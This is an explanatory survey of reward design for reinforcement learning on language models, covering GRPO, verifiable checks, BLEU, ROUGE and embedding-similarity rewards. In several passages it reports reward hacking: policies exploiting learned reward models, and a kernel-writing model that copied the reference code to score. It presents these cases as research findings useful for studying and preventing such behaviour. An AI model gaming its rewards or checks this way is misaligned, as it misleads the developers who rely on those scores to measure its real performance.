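# Reward design without ground truth: similarity scores, rubrics and combined rewards for training language models

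## Training a language model when no answer key exists

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring output more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after two earlier stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning requires a score for whatever the model writes, rather than examples to imitate, and nobody knows how to compute a trustworthy score for much of what people ask of a language model.

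Mathematics answers are easy to check because a program can compare the model's final number with the known answer, but this doesn't work for an essay, a piece of medical advice or an explanation of a tax rule. Researchers have tried several substitutes, including similarity to a good answer, the model's own probabilities, and grades from a second language model. Each approximates a careful reader's judgement, and training tends to widen any gap between the reward and that judgement.

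### From scores to a training signal

The language model being trained is called the policy, and the number assigned to each of its answers is called the reward. Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the policy based on these rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method.

Each step starts with a prompt. The policy writes a group of answers to it: 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, 16 in those for the company's later reasoning model, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A reward function scores every answer, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

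$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write that answer again and a negative one makes it less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so training pushes the probabilities of good and bad paragraphs in the same answer in the same direction. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by shifting the probabilities.

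Suppose four answers to one prompt earn rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.67 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

Training makes only answer A more likely. B and C become less likely even though their rewards are above zero, because GRPO compares an answer only with the others to the same prompt. In a group with lower rewards, an answer with a reward of 0.3 would have become more likely.

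Multiplying every reward by 10 and adding 50 gives rewards of 59, 53, 53 and 51, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 3, and leaves the advantages unchanged. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the general proof. If each reward $r$ becomes $ar + b$ with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so subtracting the mean cancels $b$ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $a$. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested four such transformations on frozen groups of answers and found no systematic change in the training coefficients.

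With a single reward, the units do not matter. A metric whose values all fall between 0.85 and 0.95 gives the same training signal as one that runs from 0 to 1, if it ranks the answers to each prompt in the same order with the same relative spacing. Squaring the four rewards above keeps their order but alters their spacing, which changes the advantages to 1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74, so the worst answer is discouraged less than before. The units do matter when a developer adds several rewards together, because the scale of each then determines how much it contributes to the sum.

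Because the advantage does not depend on the scale of the rewards, noise in a reward can produce a large update when the answers are nearly equal in quality. *ViRA* (2026) shows that if eleven of twelve answers earn the same reward and the twelfth earns slightly less, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32 however small the difference. A plainly wrong answer in a group where half are right gets only −1. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, but this helps only in the most extreme cases. When all the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

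Some researchers would drop the division by the standard deviation altogether. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers hardly vary, but that without it, hard prompts with only one or two successes count for less, even though the model may learn the most from them.

### Rewards that a program can check

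A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes three kinds: matching a known answer, running generated code against tests, and checking a constraint such as a required format. Each check usually returns 1 or 0. If a fraction $p$ of the answers in a group succeed, the advantage of a success is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and that of a failure is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single success among sixteen answers has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a single success among two. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is useful on difficult problems as long as the successes are real.

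DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, on such checks alone, with one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this stage because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. A fixed rule is harder to exploit because a wrong number gets no extra reward for confident prose or tidy headings. It also takes little enough computation to run on millions of answers, and it scores the same answer the same way each time.

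Models can still game a reward for working code. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models with such a reward to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace, or wrapped it in error-handling code. On tasks beyond the model's ability, these fakes were probably the only answers in the group to score, and dividing by the standard deviation then amplified their effect on training. The developers moved to a stronger base model and gave zero reward to any answer that called the library's own functions.

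A more basic limit is that training with a verifier mainly improves the skills the verifier checks. R1-Zero, despite its strength in mathematics, scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to general requests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. With a verifier as the only reward, the trained models scored 29.9 on the same benchmark after mathematics prompts and 35.1 after questions from many domains. A model trained on 46 times more of the multi-domain questions did no better. With a learned reward model instead of the verifier, the scores were 34.3 after mathematics prompts, 47.8 after multi-domain questions and 61.2 after chat requests. Some of that gain may be style that appeals to a judge model, since a judge model did the scoring. Still, there is little sign here that training on checkable problems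 also produces good open-ended writing.

### Three ways to lack an answer key

People use "no ground truth" for situations that differ a good deal.

Sometimes a question has one right answer, but the program fails to recognise it. In an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a rule written to match "3 hours" may reject "180 minutes". The problem is common even in mathematics. *TinyV* (2025) re-examined answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong, and counted an answer as correct if two language models both accepted it. The checker had rejected correct answers on 42.1% of about 95,000 prompts, mostly because of differences in language, format or notation. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer they are right at least 99% of the time, but they recognise only 86 to 93% of correct mathematical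 answers and 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Under GRPO, if another correct answer in the group matches the expected format, the rejected one gets a negative advantage, which trains the policy on formatting rather than science.

In other tasks, many answers are acceptable and somebody has written down a good one. For example, a physician's advice to a patient with a mildly sprained ankle might cover rest, ice and the signs that call for an X-ray. Another answer might begin with the warning signs, leave out the ice and be just as useful. The physician's text is a reference answer, which is a good answer from an expert or a strong model that other answers are compared with. Similarity to the reference is evidence of quality, but a different answer isn't necessarily worse. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that an open-ended answer can satisfy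 one part of a request and fail another, and that a single verdict of right or wrong hides this difference.

Even a simple question can have several correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a request to name a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A good scorer should give all seven similar scores and rank them above any wrong answer. Because GRPO amplifies small differences in reward, a slightly higher score for "blue" could be enough to train the model to stop giving the other six.

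The hardest tasks have no reference answer, and competent people disagree about what is good. For example, DeepSeek's fine-tuning data contains a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". One reader will want the poem to be funny and another will want it to be eerie. Asking more readers gives a better estimate of average taste, but it does not make either preference correct. The usual formal analysis leaves out this disagreement because it assumes that one unknown "ground truth reward" underlies people's preferences. When readers truly disagree, such a function can at best summarise their preferences.

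A single request can involve more than one of these situations. For example, advice about a medicine includes a dose, which is right or wrong, and a tone, which is a matter of judgement.

### Where a score can come from

Most of the research uses four sources of reward. The first is a fixed rule, which gives the verifiable reward described above. The second is a comparison with a reference answer, which measures closeness by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, the vectors a model computes to represent texts. The third is a reward model trained on past judgements to score quality. The fourth is a prompted judge, a general language model given the answer and instructions for grading it. Developers often combine these sources. The system in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) matches exact answers by rule, runs code in a sandbox, uses a trained model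 to check whether a free-form solution is equivalent to the reference, and scores search tasks with a model trained on preferences.

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

and training adjusts the scores $r$ until these probabilities fit the labels. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, which suits GRPO well. The labels need not come from people. For the helpfulness reward model in R1, DeepSeek had an earlier model of its own compare each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. It kept only pairs with a clear margin, 66,000 in all, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would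 not simply learn to like long ones. That precaution has a reason. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, list length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that preference-trained models pick up.

A judge needs no training of its own. It can choose between two answers or grade one at a time, often on a Likert scale, a numbered rating such as 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues convert these ratings to the range from 0 to 1, which has no effect under GRPO with a single reward. A coarse scale can be a problem, however, because a judge that gives every answer an 8 provides no training signal. In their tests, showing the judge a reference answer during training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 23.9% to 31.7% on a held-out part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A developer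 can also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists the known biases of judges. They may favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own writing, and they grade poorly on problems that they cannot solve themselves.

### When training pushes against the score

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek recorded a clear case when training a policy with its helpfulness model. The reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces programming problems fell.

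Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect under controlled conditions at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

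$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and beyond that point further training does harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model.

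The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to the policy's own answers. Many methods subtract a multiple of it from the objective:

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

This KL penalty keeps the policy near text for which the reward is likely to be reliable. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and standardises the rewards separately, so changing the reward's units does not change the balance between reward and penalty. The penalty does not fix a bad reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it behaved much like stopping training early and did not yield a better gold score at any given KL distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

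A metric can agree with people on existing answers and still work poorly as a training reward. Training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, and such answers may be rare or absent in the data used to test the reward model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point formally. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, benchmark accuracy across 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with results when the reward model only picked the best of sixteen finished answers. The researchers then used 17 reward models for training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Benchmark accuracy identified the weakest reward models but hardly separated the decent ones, and some top scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained.

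Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to write. They report that the theory's implications also hold for GRPO, even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which widens small gaps and should reduce the problem.

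In the second reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable reward signal, the company relied on supervised examples from human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

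## Word overlap with a reference answer as a reward

Counting shared words takes less computation than any other way of comparing an answer with a reference. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have long evaluated their systems this way, and in the 2010s some of them also used the scores as rewards, with disappointing results. In 2025 a group from the University of Maryland and two companies tried this again with modern language models and got results close to those of a learned reward model.

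### How BLEU and ROUGE-L work

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) measures how much of an answer's wording also occurs in the reference. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from 1 to 4. The precision $p_n$ is the share of the answer's n-grams that the reference also contains. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "ice ice ice" earns nothing extra. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by a brevity penalty:

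$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, an answer made up of a few safe words from the reference could get a very high score. When there are several references, an n-gram counts if any of them contains it, and $r$ is the reference length closest to $c$.

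ROUGE is a related family of scores from summarisation. ROUGE-L, as *ModeX* (2026) explains, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, rather than n-grams of a fixed length. If that sequence has $L$ words, it makes up $L/c$ of the answer and $L/r$ of the reference, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of these two shares, $2L/(c+r)$.

Suppose the reference for a sprained ankle is "Rest the ankle and put ice on it for twenty minutes."

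| Answer | Matching n-grams, $n$ = 1 to 4 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest the ankle and put heat on it for twenty minutes. | 10/11, 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Stay off your foot and keep something cold on it for twenty minutes. | 6/13, 4/12, 3/11, 2/10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The first answer recommends the wrong treatment but scores far higher because it differs from the reference by only one word. In a GRPO group of these two answers, the wrong one would have an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1.

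The correct answer scores as high as 0.30 only because it happens to end with the same five words as the reference. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) notes that exact four-word matches are rare between texts people wrote independently. A single precision of zero makes the whole product zero, so implementations usually add a small smoothing term. Very short answers also score badly. In an example from *Med-U1* (2025), a paper on training models for medical reasoning, the reference is a full sentence giving the ratio of fetal to placental weight as "about 6:1". The model answered "6:01" and scored a BLEU of 0.01. The developers switched to a score based on exact matching, with ROUGE-L as a supplement.

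### Early use in translation and summarisation

Translation and summarisation systems of the 2010s learned to predict the next word of a human-written text, but researchers judged them by BLEU or ROUGE. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed training on the test metrics themselves, with BLEU and the two-word version of ROUGE as rewards. Its method, MIXER, used next-word prediction for the first words of each text and reinforcement learning for the rest, and gradually moved the boundary towards the start. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the schedule for moving the boundary and to settings such as the learning rate. Training with a reward is especially hard when a model starts from random weights, because the updates then vary widely. O'Neill and Bollegala (2019), in *Transfer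 Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, therefore trained their captioning model by imitation for five epochs before introducing any reward.

Raising the score did not always improve the text. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of the system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) but barely changed human ratings, although the BLEU gain was under one point and the raters saw only 500 examples. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), the model trained only on ROUGE had the highest scores but the least readable summaries, so the researchers combined the ROUGE reward with ordinary training.

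Part of the problem was how the references were worded. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) tuned one system on standard references and another on paraphrases of them. The first scored 45.0 BLEU on the standard references and the second scored 39.8, but human raters gave the second a higher quality score (4.72, compared with 4.27 for the first). BLEU can also undervalue expert work. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), Google Translate got a higher BLEU score than published human translations in over 60% of cases.

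### Agreement with people's choices

Given this record, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) began *BLEUBERI* by checking how well BLEU predicts which of two existing answers people prefer. They used data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For each of 889 prompts, several language models wrote reference answers, and the researchers counted how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

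| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the 27B reward model, but the results section gives 77.6%. The second figure is more likely to be right, since it is reported with the measurements, alongside the 8B model's figure. If so, BLEU is 3.4 points behind the larger reward model rather than 1.4, but still closes about three-quarters of the gap between the length rule and that model. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

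A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while references from the tiny Qwen model did worse than the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the difference in length had a correlation of −0.78 with agreement. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful signal.

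The brevity penalty probably contributes as well. When a reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, making the answer 10% longer raises the penalty factor by 50% (a higher factor means a smaller penalty), whatever the extra words are. When the reference is 1.6 times as long, the same addition raises the factor by only 16%. With a very long reference, BLEU therefore comes closer to simply choosing the longer answer.

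ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, each agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. When BLEU and a reward model's score were put on a common scale and averaged, the result agreed with users more often than either alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

Chang and colleagues also compared domains, using 18,219 pairs and Claude's references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They attribute the poor results mainly to the many ways of writing the same expression, which is also a problem for rule-based checkers. BLEU's way of splitting text into words may also handle equations badly. The final number also has almost no weight in a long solution. If a 300-word solution matches the reference except for one wrong number, its BLEU falls by less than 1%.

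### Training on BLEU alone

The researchers took 50,000 prompts, most of them related to writing, from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with reference answers. People wrote 45% of these references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers had the base model answer every prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, sampling eight answers of up to 512 tokens for each.

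For comparison, they trained the same models with supervised fine-tuning on the references and with GRPO using the 8B reward model. They also tried random rewards, because earlier work had found that these made Qwen models better at mathematics. GPT-4.1 mini judged the results on four benchmarks of open-ended requests: MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of ArenaHard. The table gives the averages.

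| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards brought Qwen2.5-7B no meaningful improvement and made the 3B model worse, so BLEU's gains depend on the reward itself. BLEU improved the 7B model by 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model, although it was six points behind on MT-Bench. On the 3B model the gap was wider, with 3.7 points for BLEU and 6.1 for the reward model. BLEU finished slightly ahead on Llama, where all the methods were within about two points of each other. Llama's base model could hardly handle chat prompts, so it needed a round of fine-tuning on the whole pool before GRPO.

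When Chang and colleagues chose the 5,000 prompts by the reward model's own scores instead of by BLEU, the reward model's average on the 7B model was 45.8, almost the same as before, so choosing prompts by BLEU had probably not put it at much of a disadvantage.

The longer fine-tuning run weakens the case for BLEU more than the reward-model comparison does. GRPO took 1,250 steps, many more than a single pass of fine-tuning. With the same number of steps, fine-tuning on the references beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 3B model. The researchers note that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair, but a developer who already has good references should probably try fine-tuning on them first.

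The BLEU-trained model did write shorter, less repetitive answers than the fine-tuned 7B model. Its answers averaged 686 tokens with a 15.5% rate of repeated phrases, against 947 tokens and 20.1%. They were also more factual according to VeriScore, a tool that extracts the claims in an answer and checks them against web searches, but doesn't check whether they answer the question. On LongFact, a set of questions needing long factual answers, the BLEU-trained model scored 89.0, the reward-model version 87.0 and the fine-tuned one 81.6. On history questions, they scored 54.2, 50.5 and 51.4 respectively.

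Two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models without knowing which reward had produced which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second annotator strictly preferred the reward model's version in 47.5% of cases. Agreement between the two was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is decent evidence that training on BLEU did not ruin the text, but much weaker evidence that the two rewards are equally good.

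The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B version began 52% that way. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so using it can't have raised the BLEU score much. The models trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!", and Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies tendencies from Qwen's pretraining.

### Why so crude a score can work

The ankle example shows how BLEU can fail, but a policy seldom writes a near-copy of the reference, because the reference is not in its prompt. In a single pass through the data, each prompt appears only once, so the policy can't memorise the reference's wording and reuse it either. Its main way to raise BLEU is to write what good references tend to contain, such as the requested format, the standard terms for the subject and the right names and numbers.

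One Chatbot Arena user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. An answer with a heading for each language and the correct figure of 6.1 billion had a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other answer scored 0.10. Both scores are low, but GRPO would compute the same advantages for this pair as for scores of 0.9 and 0.5. But BLEU ranked about a quarter of the Chatbot Arena pairs wrongly. Over thousands of prompts, such errors largely cancel out if they are random, but a consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers, does not.

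The choice of prompts had a large effect in smaller experiments with the 7B model, each on 1,000 prompts. Training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for those with the highest initial BLEU, which was slightly below the untrained model. A likely reason is that on hard prompts some answers follow the instruction and others don't, a difference BLEU can measure. If all eight answers are acceptable, they differ in BLEU mostly because of wording, and GRPO amplifies those differences.

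The choice of references also affects the score, but references from a stronger model don't always give a higher one. On the same hard prompts, training with references from Claude gave 42.4, and training with those from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 41.9. Gemini's references gave 34.6, no better than no training. They averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512. Using five references at once gave 44.2, slightly less than the 45.3 from Tulu 3's own single references.

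These runs also support the earlier point that a score that agrees with people about finished answers isn't necessarily a good training reward. The average of BLEU and the reward model agreed with users more often than BLEU did, but training on it gave 43.9. Training on BERTScore with five references gave 44.2. All the GRPO runs were too short to show whether quality would start to fall with more training, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

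### Later tests

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared the released BLEU-trained models with models that reason before answering and learn from a strong reward model. With Qwen as the shared base model, the reasoning model averaged 30.2 and the BLEU-trained model 19.7 across three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark. With Llama, the averages were 24.0 and 11.6. The models also differed in their training prompts and use of reasoning, so the BLEU reward may account for only part of the gap. On the newer ArenaHard, the BLEU-trained Qwen model scored higher, 12.8 to 10.8.

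In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, training an 8B model to translate English literature into Chinese. The fine-tuned model they started from scored 65.74 out of 100 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. GRPO with BLEU alone lowered the score to 65.49, and GRPO with a learned reward model alone lowered it to 64.48. Adding BLEU to the learned reward at a small weight raised the score to 67.25, while doubling that weight gave 66.80. Lin and colleagues describe BLEU as a stable signal that complements the learned reward. It may have kept the policy from drifting towards translations that the reward model overrated, though they did not test this directly.

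*REVA-PO* (2026), on generating chest X-ray reports, also uses BLEU for stability, even though leaving out the "no" in "no pneumothorax" would barely lower a report's score. The researchers first considered a reward that compares the diagnoses in the generated and reference reports, which is closer to what a doctor cares about. But its scores varied widely among the four reports generated for the same X-ray, and training on it consistently collapsed early.

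## Embedding similarity to a reference answer as a reward

BLEU gave the correct advice about the sprained ankle a low score because it used different words from the reference. An encoder can avoid this problem by turning each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used the similarity between the answer's vector and the reference's vector as a reward in GRPO or a close variant. Language-model judges preferred the resulting explanations and headlines to those from other training methods, but for translation, ordinary fine-tuning on the references worked better.

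### From two texts to one number

An encoder splits a text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one. Its layers then adjust every vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so "ice" gets a different vector in advice about sprains than in a report on winter roads. The last layer produces one vector per token, and a pooling step combines these into a single embedding for the whole text. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged the token vectors by default, but also tried taking the largest value in each position and using only the vector of a special token at the start.

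Cosine similarity then compares the embedding $u$ of the answer with the embedding $v$ of the reference:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

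Suppose embeddings had two numbers and the reference were at (4, 3). An answer at (3, 4) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and an answer at (5, 0) would have 20/25, or 0.80. An answer at (8, 6) would score 1, the maximum, because it lies in the same direction as the reference.

A model's vectors don't automatically reflect similarity in meaning. BERT, a widely used encoder, learned to fill in missing words, and Reimers and Gurevych found that its averaged vectors matched people's similarity ratings rather poorly. The rank correlation was 0.55 on average, compared with 0.61 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. They raised BERT's correlation to 0.75 by fine-tuning it on about a million sentence pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

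### Matching tokens, or reading both texts together

One vector has to stand for everything in a long answer, so a single wrong detail may hardly move it. BERTScore keeps the token vectors separate. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, match each token with the most similar token in the other text. If the reference has token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the answer has $y_1, \dots, y_n$, all scaled to length 1, then

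$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, measures how well the answer covers the reference. Precision, $P$, measures how much of the answer has a counterpart in the reference, and $F_1$ is their harmonic mean. Suppose the reference is "apply ice", the answer is "use cold packs", and the tokens have these similarities:

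| | use | cold | packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **apply** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **ice** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The best matches for "apply" and "ice" are 0.9 and 0.8, so recall is 0.85. The best matches for the answer's three words are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so precision is 0.80, and $F_1$ is 0.82. BLEU would count no matching words. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more than common ones.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues illustrate the advantage of embedding similarity with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. Across the output of 363 translation and captioning systems, BERTScore's scores matched human ratings more closely than those of existing metrics. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, however, BERTScore did no better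 than BLEU as a training reward.

A cross-encoder takes the answer and the reference as one joined input and outputs a similarity score. It can therefore compare their words directly, whereas an ordinary encoder embeds each text separately. Reimers and Gurevych tested both types on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, each time leaving one topic out of training. On the unseen topic, the cross-encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for the separate embeddings.

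A cross-encoder would be practical as a reward, although the training experiments below all encode the two texts separately. Each answer is compared only with its own reference, so six answers to one prompt need six joint passes with a cross-encoder, or seven shorter passes with an ordinary encoder (six for the answers and one for the reference). The usual objection to cross-encoders is the amount of computation they need, which becomes large when every pair of texts must be compared. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million joint passes, or 65 hours on the graphics processor that Reimers and Gurevych used, while computing 10,000 embeddings takes about five seconds.

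### Why cosine values bunch together

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but in practice most values fall in a narrow band. According to the *e5 large* model card on Hugging Face, cosines from the E5 family of encoders fall between about 0.7 and 1.0 because training uses a low temperature of 0.01. E5 learns to pick the right match for a text from several candidates. Training divides each cosine by the temperature before converting it into a probability, so a cosine only 0.05 higher makes the right candidate $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as a wrong one. Beyond that, training does little to spread texts further apart. The band is likely to be even narrower in a dataset where every text shares a language, a subject and a format.

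The *e5 small v2* card adds that only the relative order of the scores matters for tasks such as search. A narrow band of scores is also harmless under GRPO if similarity is the only reward. But when a developer adds similarity to rewards that run from 0 to 1, a difference of a few hundredths in similarity has almost no influence.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues rescale BERTScore to $(s-b)/(1-b)$, where $s$ is the raw score and $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. With $b$ at 0.85, raw scores of 0.88 and 0.94 become 0.20 and 0.60. They do this only to make the scores easier to read. Because $b$ is the same for every answer, rescaling doesn't change the ranking or the GRPO advantages.

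Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used a correction that does change the ranking. They averaged the embeddings of randomly chosen texts from their dataset and subtracted each answer's similarity to this average:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(\text{answer}, \text{reference}) - \cos(\text{answer}, \text{average})\big]$$

The factor of 4 spreads the result over roughly 0 to 1. Suppose a group contains the following three answers.

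| Answer | Similarity to reference | Similarity to average | Corrected reward | Advantage, raw | Advantage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.54 | +1.15 |
| Generic | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.12 | +0.86 | −1.29 |
| Specific but weaker | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.40 | −1.40 | +0.14 |

With raw similarity as the reward, training reinforces the generic answer most, but after the correction it discourages that answer most. This happens because the correction subtracts more from answers that resemble a typical text more closely. Subtracting a constant such as 0.8 from all three scores would have changed nothing. The correction is useful when an answer scores well merely because it resembles every other explanation, but it could also penalise good habits, such as a clear layout, if most texts in the dataset share them.

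The correction also favours answers that exaggerate whatever makes the reference unusual. If the reference's own similarity to the average is 0.8, an exact copy of the reference earns 4 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.8, but a vector pointing in the direction from the average to the reference would earn about 2.5. There may be no readable text with such an embedding, and Pappone and colleagues report that their rewards stayed between about 0 and 1.

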